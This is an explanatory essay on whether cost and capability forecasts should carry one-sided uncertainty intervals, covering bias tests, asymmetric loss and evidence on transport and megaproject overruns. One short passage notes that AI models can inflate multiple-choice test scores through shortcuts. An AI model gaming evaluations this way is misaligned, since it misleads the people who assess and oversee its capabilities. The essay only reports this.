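# Whether cost and capability forecasts should carry one-sided uncertainty intervals

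## What a forecast range says, and what leaving one side open means

A forecast of an uncertain quantity, such as the cost of a bridge, can be a single number or a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Forecasters usually give the range two ends. But because public projects usually cost more than their planners estimated, some might propose that the real uncertainty about a cost lies above the estimate and that forecasters should state it only on that side. A similar proposal concerns tests of what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do. Whether either proposal is sound depends on what a range means and on which of several things people mean by "one-sided" uncertainty.

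### From a single number to a range

A single-number forecast is a *point forecast*, and its *forecast error* is the actual outcome minus the forecast. A project that was forecast to cost 100 and ends up costing 130 has an error of +30, an overrun. A point forecast does not show how large its error might be. For that reason, *The Need for Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) cost-estimating guidance, considers a point forecast insufficient for good decisions about a program.

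A project's final cost, in millions, might follow a *lognormal* distribution with a median of 100 and a log standard deviation of 0.4. The cost is as likely to end above the median as below it. Lognormal uncertainty is multiplicative, so the cost is also as likely to end above 1.5 times the median as below the median divided by 1.5. The log standard deviation of 0.4 corresponds to a typical factor of about 1.49 (e^0.4), so roughly two outcomes in three fall between 67 and 149. Multiplying 100 by 1.5 adds 50, while dividing it by 1.5 subtracts only 33, so the distribution has a longer tail on the expensive side, which statisticians call *skew*. An article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #108* found that lognormal curves fitted cost growth fairly well in every cost category examined except data.

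When costs are skewed, the figures usually used as "the estimate" differ. The most likely cost (the *mode*) is about 85. The *mean*, the average over many projects of this kind, is about 108. A *percentile* is the value that the cost will stay at or below with a given probability, so P50 is the median, and the cost will stay at or below P80 four times out of five.

| Figure the forecaster states | What it is | Chance that the cost ends higher | Average forecast error |
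|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | mode | 66% | +23 |
| 100 | median (P50) | 50% | +8 |
| 108 | mean | 42% | 0 |
| 140 | P80 | 20% | −32 |
| 167 | P90 | 10% | −59 |

*What are confidence intervals?*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a *two-sided interval*, which has both a lower and an upper bound, from a *one-sided interval*, which has only one of them. NIST describes intervals for unknown averages, but intervals for future costs can take the same two forms. For the example project, the usual two-sided 80% interval runs from about 60 to about 167, with a 10% chance that the cost falls below it and a 10% chance that the cost falls above it. The one-sided 80% interval is "at most 140".

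Both statements are correct, and each has an 80% probability. A reader can see from "60 to 167" where the cost will probably land, including how low it might plausibly be. "At most 140" gives a treasurer the amount that would be enough four times out of five, but doesn't show whether much of it is likely to be left over.

A two-sided 80% interval splits the 20% chance of being wrong evenly between its two ends, while a one-sided 80% interval with only an upper end puts all 20% above it. The one-sided ceiling is therefore lower, at 140 rather than 167, and the cost is twice as likely to exceed it. PNNL's *One-Sided Confidence Interval*, from a US national laboratory's sampling software, recommends one side to a surveyor who wants the tightest upper bound on the lead in a plot of soil. The lower ceiling can mislead somebody worried about overruns, though, because switching from a two-sided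 to a one-sided 80% interval makes the project look cheaper. Keeping the ceiling at 167 requires a one-sided 90% interval. The bound also doesn't show how far the cost might exceed it. In the example, costs above 140 average about 178.

### Coverage, and why the percentage is not enough

*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If a forecaster issues 80% intervals for a hundred projects, about eighty of the outcomes should fall inside them. One project is not enough to judge whether the intervals have the stated coverage, since a fifth of outcomes should fall outside.

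Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) point out in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that for any continuous distribution, many intervals have the same coverage, so a forecaster needs a further rule for choosing among them. The "60 to 167" above is the equal-tailed 80% interval, which leaves 10% probability outside each end. The shortest 80% interval for the same project is about 49 to 148. "At most 140" and "at least 71" are also 80% intervals. The first is in effect 0 to 140, since a cost cannot fall below zero, and the second has no upper limit.

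A forecaster can also get good coverage with a range too wide to be useful, such as 0 to 1,000, which would contain practically every outcome. To discourage this, forecasting competitions commonly use a penalty that the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972 and that Brehmer and Gneiting defend for equal-tailed intervals. For an 80% interval, the penalty is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. The range 60 to 167 gets a penalty of 107 if the cost falls inside it and 237 if the cost is 180. The range 0 to 1,000 always gets a penalty of at least 1,000.

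The same mathematics gives a penalty for a forecast that states only one end of the range. For a P80 figure, each million by which the actual cost exceeds the figure is penalized four times as heavily as each million by which it falls below. A forecaster who reports only a ceiling is therefore still penalized for setting it too high, though less than for setting it too low by the same amount.

Choosing which type of interval to report after seeing the result can make the stated coverage wrong. Feldman and Cousins, in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, describe an experimenter searching for a very small effect who publishes an upper limit when the measurement is small and a two-sided interval when it is large. Either type has the advertised 90% coverage if used consistently, but when the experimenter switches between them and the true value is twice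 the measurement's standard error, the published intervals contain it only 85% of the time. Feldman and Cousins call this habit "flip-flopping" and give a construction that avoids it. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) replies that the effect is not very significant in relative terms and that the cure brings difficulties of its own. The drop from 90% to 85% is indeed modest, but the same problem applies to cost forecasts. An agency that decides to report only upper bounds because of how its past projects went avoids the problem, since it chooses before seeing the new estimate. If it looks at each new estimate before deciding which end to publish, its percentages will overstate how reliable its intervals are.

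### Bias and skew

*Bias* is a non-zero average, or median, forecast error over many forecasts. It depends on how forecasts compare with outcomes, whereas skew depends only on the distribution of outcomes, and either can occur without the other. In the table above, the distribution has the same skew in every row, yet the forecaster who states 108 has no bias on average, the one who states 85 is 23 too low on average, and the one who states 140 is 32 too high. The choice between mean and median also matters. A forecaster who always states 100 will see as many underruns as overruns but will still run out of money over a long series of projects, because the overruns are bigger.

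When component costs are skewed, adding up their most likely values can easily give a biased total. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* works through a program to buy 32 unmanned aircraft. Each of seven components has a minimum, a most likely and a maximum cost, and for some of them the maximum is much further from the most likely cost than the minimum is. Software, for instance, could cost about $3 million less per aircraft than its most likely cost, or about $17 million more. The most likely costs add up to $2.47 billion. When the analysts simulate thousands of programs, drawing each component's cost at random from its range, only about 15% cost that much or less, even though nobody lied or was optimistic about any one component. The P50 is $2.61 billion and the P80 is $2.79 billion.

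The error in the total can even run in the opposite direction from most of the individual errors. Jorgensen, in University of Oslo slides on software cost estimation, shows a project in which the developers overestimated most of the tasks but the estimate for the whole project was 15% too low. That can happen when many of the remaining tasks run so far over their estimates that the overruns outweigh the savings on the overestimated tasks.

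A record of past estimates can also show bias that no amount of skew would explain. In *Improving Project Management in the Department of Energy* (1999), the National Research Council reasoned that if the department's estimates were the means of distributions with a long tail of high costs, fewer than half of its projects should cost more than estimated. (The Council calls this shape "skewed to the left", but the usual term is right-skewed.) The department's record did not fit that pattern. On its environmental clean-up projects, allowances for the unexpected averaged about 15 to 20% while costs grew by 48% on average, and the Council concluded that the department's estimates were not expected costs.

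### The proposal

The strongest short argument for one-sided intervals is that a two-sided range misleads when experience shows that surprises nearly always run in one direction. The favorable end describes outcomes that hardly ever happen, and politicians and managers are tempted to plan on them. Including it also makes the uncertainty look balanced when it isn't. On this view, the forecaster should state only the side on which reality will miss the estimate.

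The best-known wording of the premise comes from *The Black Swan* (2007), by the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb. Linesight's *Risk, uncertainty and contingency on large capital projects* opens with the passage, in which Taleb writes that "the unexpected has a one-sided effect with projects", almost always raising costs and delaying completion. He allows for exceptions such as the Empire State Building, which was finished early and under budget, but considers them very rare today.

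A failed test of an AI model looks like a similar case, because better *elicitation* (the prompts, tools, attempts and further training used to draw out an ability) might have produced a success. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound, not an upper one. That would suggest reporting a score as "at least 30%", with no upper limit. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models can also inflate their scores on multiple-choice tests by using shortcuts.

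Linesight, a construction consultancy, advises an owner with many projects to budget each at P50, reasoning that an overrun on one will be offset by an underrun on another. It does not draw the one-sided conclusion from Taleb's remark, and it cites a review in which 56% of UK projects finished within their construction budgets. This advice makes sense only if underruns happen and someone has estimated how large they are.

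### Four things called one-sided

The proposal draws much of its force from a word with at least four meanings:

- a one-sided *record*, in which most past forecast errors have the same sign;
- a *skewed distribution*, in which one tail is longer than the other;
- a one-sided *report*, such as "at most 140", which states one end and leaves the other open;
- one-sided *data*, which can show that a quantity is above some value, or below it, but not both.

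The proposal recommends reporting one-sided intervals. Taleb's remark describes a one-sided record of forecast errors, and perhaps a skewed distribution, but neither is enough to justify the recommendation.

Suppose a forecaster states 40 for the example project. The cost will exceed that forecast about 99 times in 100, but the distribution of the cost has not changed. The two-sided 80% interval is still 60 to 167, and all of it lies above the forecast. The forecaster should correct this by raising the forecast. Outcomes will then fall on both sides of the new figure, and the lower end of the interval will be as meaningful as before. So Taleb could be entirely right about the direction of surprises relative to the estimates that builders actually give, and the lower end of a well-made range would still be meaningful.

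Skew calls for a two-sided range that extends further on one side than the other. The interval from 60 to 167 already does this, extending 40 below the median and 67 above it. If a forecaster instead keeps the point forecast and draws the error bar only upward, as in "100, possibly up to 140", the resulting interval covers just 30% of the outcomes in the example, because half of them fall below 100 and another fifth above 140.

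A better reason for a one-sided report is that the reader cares about only one side. In a chapter on engineering statistics, Maghsoodloo (2015) bases the choice on whether smaller values are better, larger values are better, or a middle value is best; for a car's braking distance, only an upper limit matters. This reason depends on the decision, and it would hold even if the distribution were symmetric and the forecaster unbiased.

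One-sided data raise a different problem, because they may really have no bound on one side. Reliability engineers constantly deal with such data. JMP's *Reliability Analysis* describes a test of 100 computer chips in which 80 are still working after the first week. The engineers have only a lower bound on the lifetime of each of those 80, and statisticians call such observations *right-censored*. When a concentration is too low for a chemical assay to detect, the chemist has only an upper bound. The title of Taleb's *The Black Swan* refers to an asymmetry of this kind, not to the one in the remark about builders. In the prologue, reproduced in MacTutor's *Prologue to The Black Swan*, a single black swan overturns a belief that millions of white ones could never have proved.

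Even with one-sided data, a forecaster can sometimes report a two-sided interval. Suppose the example project has already spent 120 and is not finished. The accounts show only that the final cost will be more than 120. But if the original distribution was sound and the spending provides no other information, the forecaster can cut off everything below 120 and rescale the rest, which gives a new two-sided 80% interval of roughly 125 to 210. The upper end comes entirely from the assumed distribution, which is based on knowledge of how projects of this type turn out. A forecaster without that knowledge can report only the lower bound of 120.

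## How bias in past forecasts is detected

A forecaster whose estimates are too low on average should raise them, but a run of overruns can also be bad luck. An analyst can use a statistical test to calculate how often luck alone would produce a record at least as lopsided as the one observed. That frequency is the *p-value*, and most researchers treat one below 0.05 as evidence of bias. There are several tests because forecasts can be off-center in several ways, and the same record can pass one and fail another.

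### Counting the misses and averaging them

Suppose a public agency has finished twelve projects with these errors, as percentages of the original estimates: −8, −4, 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 14, 17, 20 and 144. Ten projects overran and two underran. The mean error is 19% and the median error is 9.5%.

The *sign test*, which uses the binomial distribution, checks whether overruns and underruns are equally common, ignoring the size of the errors. If they were equally common, each project would be like a coin toss, and there would be 4,096 equally likely sequences for the twelve projects. Of these, 66 contain ten overruns, 12 contain eleven and one contains twelve, so the chance of at least ten overruns is 79 in 4,096, or about 0.019. Ten underruns would have been just as surprising, so the analyst doubles the figure to get a two-sided p-value of about 0.039. With nine overruns instead of ten, the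 p-value would have been about 0.15.

The *t-test* checks whether the mean error differs from zero. The analyst divides the mean by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the errors divided by the square root of their number. Here the standard deviation is about 40, so the standard error is about 11.6 and the ratio is 19/11.6, or 1.64. For twelve errors that gives a p-value of about 0.13, which is inconclusive. The p-value is this high because one project overran by 144%, which raises the standard deviation far more than it raises the mean. If that project had overrun by 24% instead, the mean error would have been only 9%, but the p-value would have been 0.007, which is much stronger evidence of bias.

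The two tests give different results partly because they detect different kinds of bias. *Nonparametric Tests for Bias in Estimates and Forecasts*, from the US Census Bureau, uses the sign test for bias in the median and a separate statistic for bias in the mean. In the lognormal example above, a forecaster who always states the median will pass the sign test but, given enough projects, fail the t-test. One who always states the mean will pass the t-test and, given enough projects, fail the sign test, but an analyst would need about 300 projects to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing that forecaster's 42% overrun rate from 50%. A treasury that pays for all the projects should care more about the mean, even though it is harder to estimate from a few skewed results.

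Analysts sometimes add a *Mann–Whitney test*, which compares the sizes of overruns and underruns. In the example, there are 20 ways to pair an overrun with an underrun, and the overrun is larger in 16 of them. If overruns and underruns were typically the same size, a split at least this uneven would occur 27% of the time. With only two underruns, the test can detect little. Even if both had been smaller than every overrun, the p-value would have been 0.03. *Cost Underestimation in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) covered 258 transport projects, and both its sign test and its Mann–Whitney test gave p-values below 0.001.

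A significant Mann–Whitney result is weaker evidence of bias than a significant sign test, because skewed costs alone can produce it. If a forecaster states the exact median of a lognormal cost, overruns will typically be larger than underruns.

### Checking the slope and both ends of the range

Forecast errors can average zero and still depend on the forecast. Suppose an agency's small projects tend to come in under their estimates and its large projects tend to overrun. The average error might be zero, but anybody who saw a large estimate could predict an overrun.

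The usual check comes from Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. The analyst fits a straight line to past results:

actual = a + b × forecast

If the forecasts need no correction, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. Suppose the fitted line is actual = −20 + 1.2 × forecast. On average, a project forecast to cost 50 will cost 40, one forecast to cost 100 will cost 100, and one forecast to cost 200 will cost 220. If the average forecast is 100, the mean error is zero and a t-test of the mean error will find no bias, but the line shows how to improve nearly every forecast. The analyst tests a = 0 and b = 1 together because the two estimates are closely linked. A line with too high an intercept and too low a slope can fit the points almost as well as the line with a = 0 and b = 1. Each estimate alone may therefore be consistent with unbiased forecasts even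 when the pair is not.

*Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) applied this joint test to a large collection of quarterly US forecasts made since 1968. The inflation forecasts did very badly, while forecasts of several other variables did much better. Economists also extend the regression with other facts the forecaster knew at the time, such as the size of the last error. If such a fact helps predict the next error, the forecaster was not making full use of it, and economists call the forecast *inefficient*.

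All of these tests use single-number forecasts. When a forecaster gives ranges, the analyst can test coverage, and should test each end separately. Suppose a forecaster has issued forty equal-tailed 80% intervals. About four outcomes should have landed above them and about four below. If eight landed above and none below, overall coverage is still exactly 80%, so a test of overall coverage would not detect the imbalance. A chi-squared test on the three counts (below, inside and above) gives a p-value of about 0.02.

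If costs exceeded the upper ends of a forecaster's intervals twice as often as promised and never fell below the lower ends, the forecaster should move the intervals up. The absence of costs below the lower ends is part of the evidence that the intervals were in the wrong place, so it is not a reason to leave those ends out. If the forecaster had published only the upper ends, an analyst could still have found that costs exceeded them too often, but could not have known whether the intervals were too low or merely too narrow.

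### What weakens the tests

If the agency's true chance of an overrun were 70%, which is a serious bias in the median, a sign test on twelve projects would reach significance only about one time in four. A non-significant result from such a short record is not evidence that the forecasts are unbiased. Large errors in both directions also make bias harder to detect, because they increase the standard error of the mean. *Ex post evaluation of the official short term fiscal forecasts* (2024) found bias in current-year forecasts of Finland's budget balance but no significant bias in forecasts of its debt or expenditure, although the absolute errors were large on average.

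Short records also make regression tests unreliable, because their p-values are approximations that work best with many observations. The sign test and related tests avoid this problem because their probabilities are calculated exactly, by counting possible outcomes. Campbell and Ghysels (1995) used such tests on US federal budget projections. They confirmed the bias that regressions had suggested in the spending forecasts, but found fewer biased series among the revenue forecasts. Their *An Empirical Analysis of the Canadian Budget Process* found little cause for concern in seventeen years of finance ministry forecasts.

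Twelve overlapping forecasts can also contain much less information than twelve independent ones. A ministry that makes a three-year forecast every year has three forecasts open at any time, so one recession will affect all three. *Testable implications of forecast optimality* notes that, even under the standard assumptions, a good forecaster's errors should be uncorrelated only for one-period-ahead forecasts. If each error is the sum of three equally variable yearly surprises, neighboring errors share two of the three. Twelve such forecasts then estimate the average error about as precisely as four independent ones. An analyst who ignores the overlap will find bias too often.

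Errors in forecasts for the same period may not be independent either. A jump in steel prices can raise the cost of every bridge under construction, so a hundred overruns may partly be one event counted a hundred times. If the errors of any two projects have a correlation of just 0.1, a hundred projects estimate the mean error only about as precisely as nine independent ones would. *Fiscal Forecasting Rationality Among Expert Forecasters* examined private experts' budget forecasts for four rich countries between 1993 and 2023. Tests over the full period rejected the hypothesis that the experts used information well, but this was because they were too pessimistic after a few big shocks, such as the financial crisis and the pandemic. In normal times they took economic and political news into account.

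Statistical agencies revise economic data for years, which is mostly not a problem with project accounts. A growth forecast may therefore be close to the first published figure and far from the final one. Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, compare US forecasts going back to 1968 with the figures as they stood in 2024, and warn that using the data available at the time might lead to different conclusions.

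Some forecasts depend on policies that later change. A budget office may forecast the deficit assuming that current law stays in force. If the legislature then cuts taxes, the deficit will exceed the forecast even if the office was right about everything else. When legislatures cut taxes more often than they raise them, the deficit forecasts will tend to be too low for years without any fault in the forecasting. An analyst can subtract the estimated effect of the new laws from each error, but that estimate is also uncertain and often comes from the same office.

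### Aiming off-center on purpose

Bias that remains after all these checks is not necessarily a mistake. The tests of the mean error and the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression rest on the assumption that the forecaster wants to minimize the average squared error. By that measure, the mean is the best forecast, and errors of +20 and −20 are equally bad. A forecaster who considers one kind of error worse than the other will do better by forecasting above or below the mean.

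Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, worked out how far away. One of the penalties that they studied is *linex* loss, short for linear-exponential. Apart from a scale factor, the penalty for an error e is

exp(ae) − ae − 1

where a is now a measure of how unequally the forecaster treats the two kinds of error, and has nothing to do with the intercept of the regression. When a is positive, the penalty grows roughly exponentially for overruns and roughly linearly for underruns. With a = 0.1, an overrun of 20 is almost four times as bad as an underrun of 20, and an overrun of 50 is about 35 times as bad as an underrun of 50.

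Suppose the actual cost follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the forecaster states f, the error is also normal, with mean m = μ − f and the same standard deviation. The average of exp(ae) for a normal error is exp(am + a²σ²/2), so the expected penalty is

exp(am + a²σ²/2) − am − 1

The forecaster chooses f, and thereby m, to make this as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

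a × exp(am + a²σ²/2) − a = 0

The exponential must therefore equal 1, so its exponent must be zero, which means that m = −aσ²/2. The best forecast is

f = μ + aσ²/2

If the expected cost is 100, the standard deviation is 10 and a is 0.1, the forecaster should state 105. Only 31% of such projects will overrun, and the average error will be −5. An analyst with enough data would correctly detect bias, but the forecaster has done nothing wrong, because stating 100 would have raised the expected penalty by about 30%.

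The shift is proportional to the variance, so doubling the standard deviation to 20 quadruples it, and the best forecast becomes 120. The expected penalty for stating 100 would then be more than three times as high as for stating 120. A deliberate bias should therefore increase with uncertainty. Christoffersen and Diebold show that a forecaster who always adds the same average shift can do worse in calm periods than one who adds none. If large projects are less certain than small ones, a rational forecaster shifts the estimates for large projects further, so the slope of the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression will differ from 1.

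Other unequal penalties change which forecast is best. If each unit of overrun carries one fixed penalty and each unit of underrun another, the best forecast is a percentile. Forecasters may also differ in what they mean by a single number. A planner who reports the most likely cost of a project whose possible costs are skewed upward will be too low on average without having misjudged anything. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) develops tests for forecasts that might be means, medians, modes or something in between.

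A planner who dreads overruns will estimate high and produce mostly underruns. Deliberate bias can therefore explain a record full of overruns only if the people who made the estimates had more to lose from a high estimate than from a low one, perhaps because a high estimate might have stopped the project.

### Estimating what the forecaster minded

Forecasters rarely publish how heavily they penalize forecasts that are too high or too low. *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2002) therefore estimates the penalties that would make the observed forecasts rational. In the version economists use most, the penalty is the square of the error, multiplied by α if the outcome is above the forecast and by 1 − α if it is below. At α = 0.5, the forecaster treats both kinds of error equally. At α = 0.4, forecasting too high carries 1.5 times the penalty of forecasting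 too low by the same amount.

A forecaster with this penalty raises the forecast until α times the total of the positive errors (overruns) equals (1 − α) times the total of the negative errors (underruns). So the simplest estimate of α is the underruns' share of the total absolute error. For the twelve projects, the underruns total 12 and the overruns 240, so α is 12/252, or about 0.05. The agency's forecasts would be rational if it minded overestimating twenty times as much as underestimating.

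Some value of α will fit any record that contains both kinds of error, so the estimate alone cannot show that the forecaster was rational. The real test uses facts that the forecaster knew at the time. Suppose the six projects with the largest overruns were all tunnels. The other six had underruns totaling 12 and overruns totaling 23, which implies α = 0.34, while the tunnels had no underruns at all, which implies α = 0. No single attitude explains both groups. The planners knew which projects were tunnels and should have raised those estimates, whatever their penalties were. Elliott and colleagues' *J-test* checks whether the values of α implied by different pieces of information differ by more than chance would explain. (Six projects in each group would be too few for a reliable answer.)

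Elliott and colleagues published the method in 2005 as *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*. They first applied it to budget deficit forecasts by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD for the G7 countries, and found that allowing for unequal penalties for forecasting too high and too low could considerably change conclusions about whether the forecasts were rational.

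*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) examines 108 participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of US economic forecasters, each with at least 20 quarters of predictions. Ninety of the 108 underpredicted growth in nominal output on average. The Mincer–Zarnowitz test rejected unbiasedness at the 5% level for 29 of the 108, when chance alone would produce about five rejections. The count of 90 is weaker evidence of bias than it would be if the forecasters' errors were independent, because many of them answered the same surveys and missed the same booms.

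The analysis was then repeated with seven sets of information. Tests that assumed equal penalties rejected rationality for between 19 and 56 forecasters, depending on the set. Tests that let α vary rejected it for no forecasters with four of the sets and for between five and seven with two others. Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5, so a fairly mild dislike of forecasting growth too high would account for the bias.

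That is reasonable evidence that unequal penalties matter, but much weaker evidence that the forecasters were rational. If all 108 had been rational, a well-calibrated test should have rejected about five by chance. The test rejected none, which suggests that it seldom rejects anyone with such short records, and Elliott and colleagues warn that its power is probably low. They also show that the older tests can err the other way, missing even a large inefficiency when a forecaster's mistakes and preferences push the forecasts in opposite directions.

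A better check is whether forecasters with more to lose from one kind of error show more bias. Elliott and colleagues tested this with the Livingston survey, which records where each forecaster works. The estimates of α were closer to 0.5, the value for equal penalties, for six academics than for 12 industry economists and 15 bank economists. At the 10% level, the tests rejected the joint hypothesis of rationality and equal penalties for none of the academics, one of the industry economists and six of the bank economists. The pattern fits the theory, although the groups are very small.

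The bias in the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts changed direction. Capistrán (2008), in *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts*, found that staff tended to forecast inflation too low from late 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, and too high from then until mid-1998. Averaging the errors over the whole period would partly cancel the two biases. Capistrán's estimates imply that the Fed minded inflation below its target more than inflation above it before Volcker's arrival, and the reverse afterward. The forecasts were rational given those preferences. However, inflation rose through much of the 1970s and fell afterward, so forecasters who were slow to notice would have made similar errors. Allowing a different α for each period makes it easier to explain both biases as deliberate.

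Other results depend heavily on which information the analyst uses. Lee and Wang estimated α for the average forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using data up to 2019. They compared estimates based on all the available information, a minimal set, and a set that a statistical procedure selected as relevant and valid.

| Quarterly growth in | α, all information | α, minimal set | α, selected set | p-value for rationality, selected set |
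|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal output | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Prices | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Consumption | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Residential investment | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The output and price forecasts are consistent with equal penalties for forecasting too high and too low, regardless of the set used. For residential investment, the forecasters' apparent attitude changes with the set, from neutral to clearly averse to forecasting too high. With the selected set, the consumption forecasts fail the rationality test even though the method allows for unequal penalties, so unequal penalties of this type can't explain all of their errors. Krüger and LeCrone (2019), in *Forecast Evaluation Under Asymmetric Loss*, found in simulations that the method estimates the degree of asymmetry precisely, but real forecasters may not have penalties of the type the method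 assumes.

An estimate of α also has to be believable. Elliott and colleagues compare the problem to a puzzle in finance, where investors would need an implausibly strong dislike of risk to explain the high past returns on shares. An α of 0.4 for a bank economist is easy to accept. The value of 0.05 for the twelve projects would mean that planners regarded an estimate 10% too high as twenty times worse than one 10% too low, and anyone making that claim would have to show what the planners stood to lose. Elliott and colleagues call for data on how much forecasters lose from each kind of error.

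A treasury can correct the agency's estimates without knowing whether they are too low because that suited the planners or because of an honest mistake. If the treasury pays for overruns, both are equally harmful to it. The reason matters more for whether the correction will last, since planners who want low estimates can respond by lowering them further.

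## How often public projects cost more than estimated

Much of the evidence on overruns comes from the Danish economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg and his co-authors. Their best-known finding, from 2002, is that 86% of transport projects cost more than estimated. In the much larger dataset in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026), only 51% of projects did (5,596 of 11,011). That dataset covers 23 types of project, from solar farms to the Olympic Games, and nearly half of the projects are in IT.

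### The 2002 study

Flyvbjerg and colleagues spent four years collecting data for their 2002 study. They found cost records for 343 projects and rejected 85, mostly because the figures were unreliable or dated from before the project was finished. The remaining 258 were roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries, completed between 1927 and 1998 and worth about $90 billion.

For each project, the researchers compared the actual construction cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. They put both figures in constant prices so that general inflation would not count as an overrun. The estimate used to measure an overrun is called the *baseline*.

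Costs exceeded estimates by 28% on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. The sign test and the Mann–Whitney test showed that overruns were both more common and larger than underruns.

| Type | Projects | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38.4 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62.4 |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 29.9 |
| All | 258 | 27.6% | 38.7 |

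The overall average depends on the mix of projects. Two thirds were roads, which had the smallest overruns, and weighting the three types equally would raise the average to 33%. Overruns also varied by location, averaging 65% for 16 railways outside Europe and North America and 8% for 24 North American roads.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also found no significant trend in the size of overruns over time, whether they dated projects by the decision to build (111 projects, p = 0.22) or by completion (246 projects, p = 0.28). These tests don't establish their conclusion that planners had learned nothing in 70 years, because a slow improvement could easily go undetected when overruns vary this much.

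### Which estimate, and which projects?

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked the study's methods and called its conclusions "akin to being fake news". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in a similar tone in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. The two groups disagreed about the baseline, the sample and the causes of overruns.

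Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that measuring overruns from the estimate made at the decision to build inflates them, and preferred to measure from the budget set when the main contract is signed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract budget is right for judging whether contractors deliver what they promised. But a government decides whether to build before that budget exists, so judging whether the decision was well informed requires the earlier estimate.

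The reply is convincing, but it also means that an overrun percentage can't be interpreted without its baseline. *Cost overruns in Australian Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Terrill, Coates and Danks, 2016) found that costs rose by 15% on average before the main contract and by another 9% afterward, so an analyst who measured from the contract would have missed most of the increase.

Whether a project counts as over or under budget can depend on the choice of baseline. *The rise of megaprojects* (Terrill, Emslie and Moran, 2020) describes Metro Northwest, a Sydney rail line. The state government first estimated its cost at A$6.7 billion in 2010. A new government added upgrades to the plan, and its 2013 budget put the cost at A$8.3 billion. The line opened in 2019 and won praise for coming in under budget. It cost A$7.3 billion, which was 12% below the 2013 figure but 9% above the 2010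 estimate.

Inflation can also add to reported overruns. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) reports that the budget for the Paris 2024 Olympics rose from €3.6 billion to €8.8 billion, an increase of 146% before adjusting for inflation and 115% after. By the time of that study, Los Angeles had raised its forecast for the 2028 Games from $5.3 billion to $6.8 billion. Some of that increase may be inflation, since bids for the Games leave it out and later budgets often include it.

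On the sample, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that the 258 projects did not represent transport projects in general, and calculated that a representative sample would have needed 383. They also pointed to five studies of highways in individual US states as larger and more reliable. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that:

- the 2002 article had itself explained why the sample was probably unrepresentative;
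- the size of the population hardly affects the sample size needed, so that an opinion poll in Iceland needs as many respondents as one in the United States;
- the highway projects cost between $1 million and $5 million on average, against $349 million for their own;
- one of the five studies had analyzed 106 projects rather than 817, and had deliberately included those with large overruns.

The sample was large enough to give a significant result, but that shows only that the overruns were not due to chance in which projects entered the sample. It does not show that well-documented projects resemble poorly documented ones. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think their sample understates overruns, because well-run projects keep better records and managers hide embarrassing figures. That is plausible, but auditors and researchers also have more reason to document a project that went badly, which could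 bias the sample in the other direction.

### When missing evidence counts as success

One way to avoid this problem is to follow every project from its announcement. Terrill and colleagues at the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, did this using a consultancy's database of planned investments. Of 542 road and rail projects costing more than A$20 million and completed between 2001 and 2015, only 34% overran. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui quoted the institute's work as evidence that most projects cost close to the amount announced.

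Flyvbjerg and colleagues objected to how the institute had handled gaps in the records. Its researchers had no early cost data for 68% of the projects and assumed that these had no early overruns. If they found no public evidence of an overrun, they counted the project as on budget. The researchers acknowledged that their figures might understate overruns as a result.

Counting projects with missing cost data as on budget can greatly lower the measured overrun rate. If an analyst can find the costs of only half of all projects, and 65% of those overran, counting the other half as on budget gives an overrun rate of 33%. Terrill and colleagues also collected data by hand on 51 projects, and 65% of those had overrun. Project size explains part of the gap between 34% and 65%, since the 51 projects each cost more than A$100 million and larger projects overrun more often. Still, the 34% is better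 read as the share of projects with a documented overrun than as the share that overran.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also complained that the institute had discarded 56 projects as outliers and so had removed real overruns along with any errors. The institute excluded projects with recorded overruns above 520%, the highest figure among the 51 projects. But according to Terrill and colleagues, it also excluded projects with underruns of more than 50%.

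### Fat tails

The 2026 dataset measures overruns in constant prices from the final investment decision, which is close to the baseline of the 2002 study. These are 12 of its 23 project types:

| Type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
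| Bridges | 61 | 26% | 21% |
| Tunnels | 69 | 36% | 28% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
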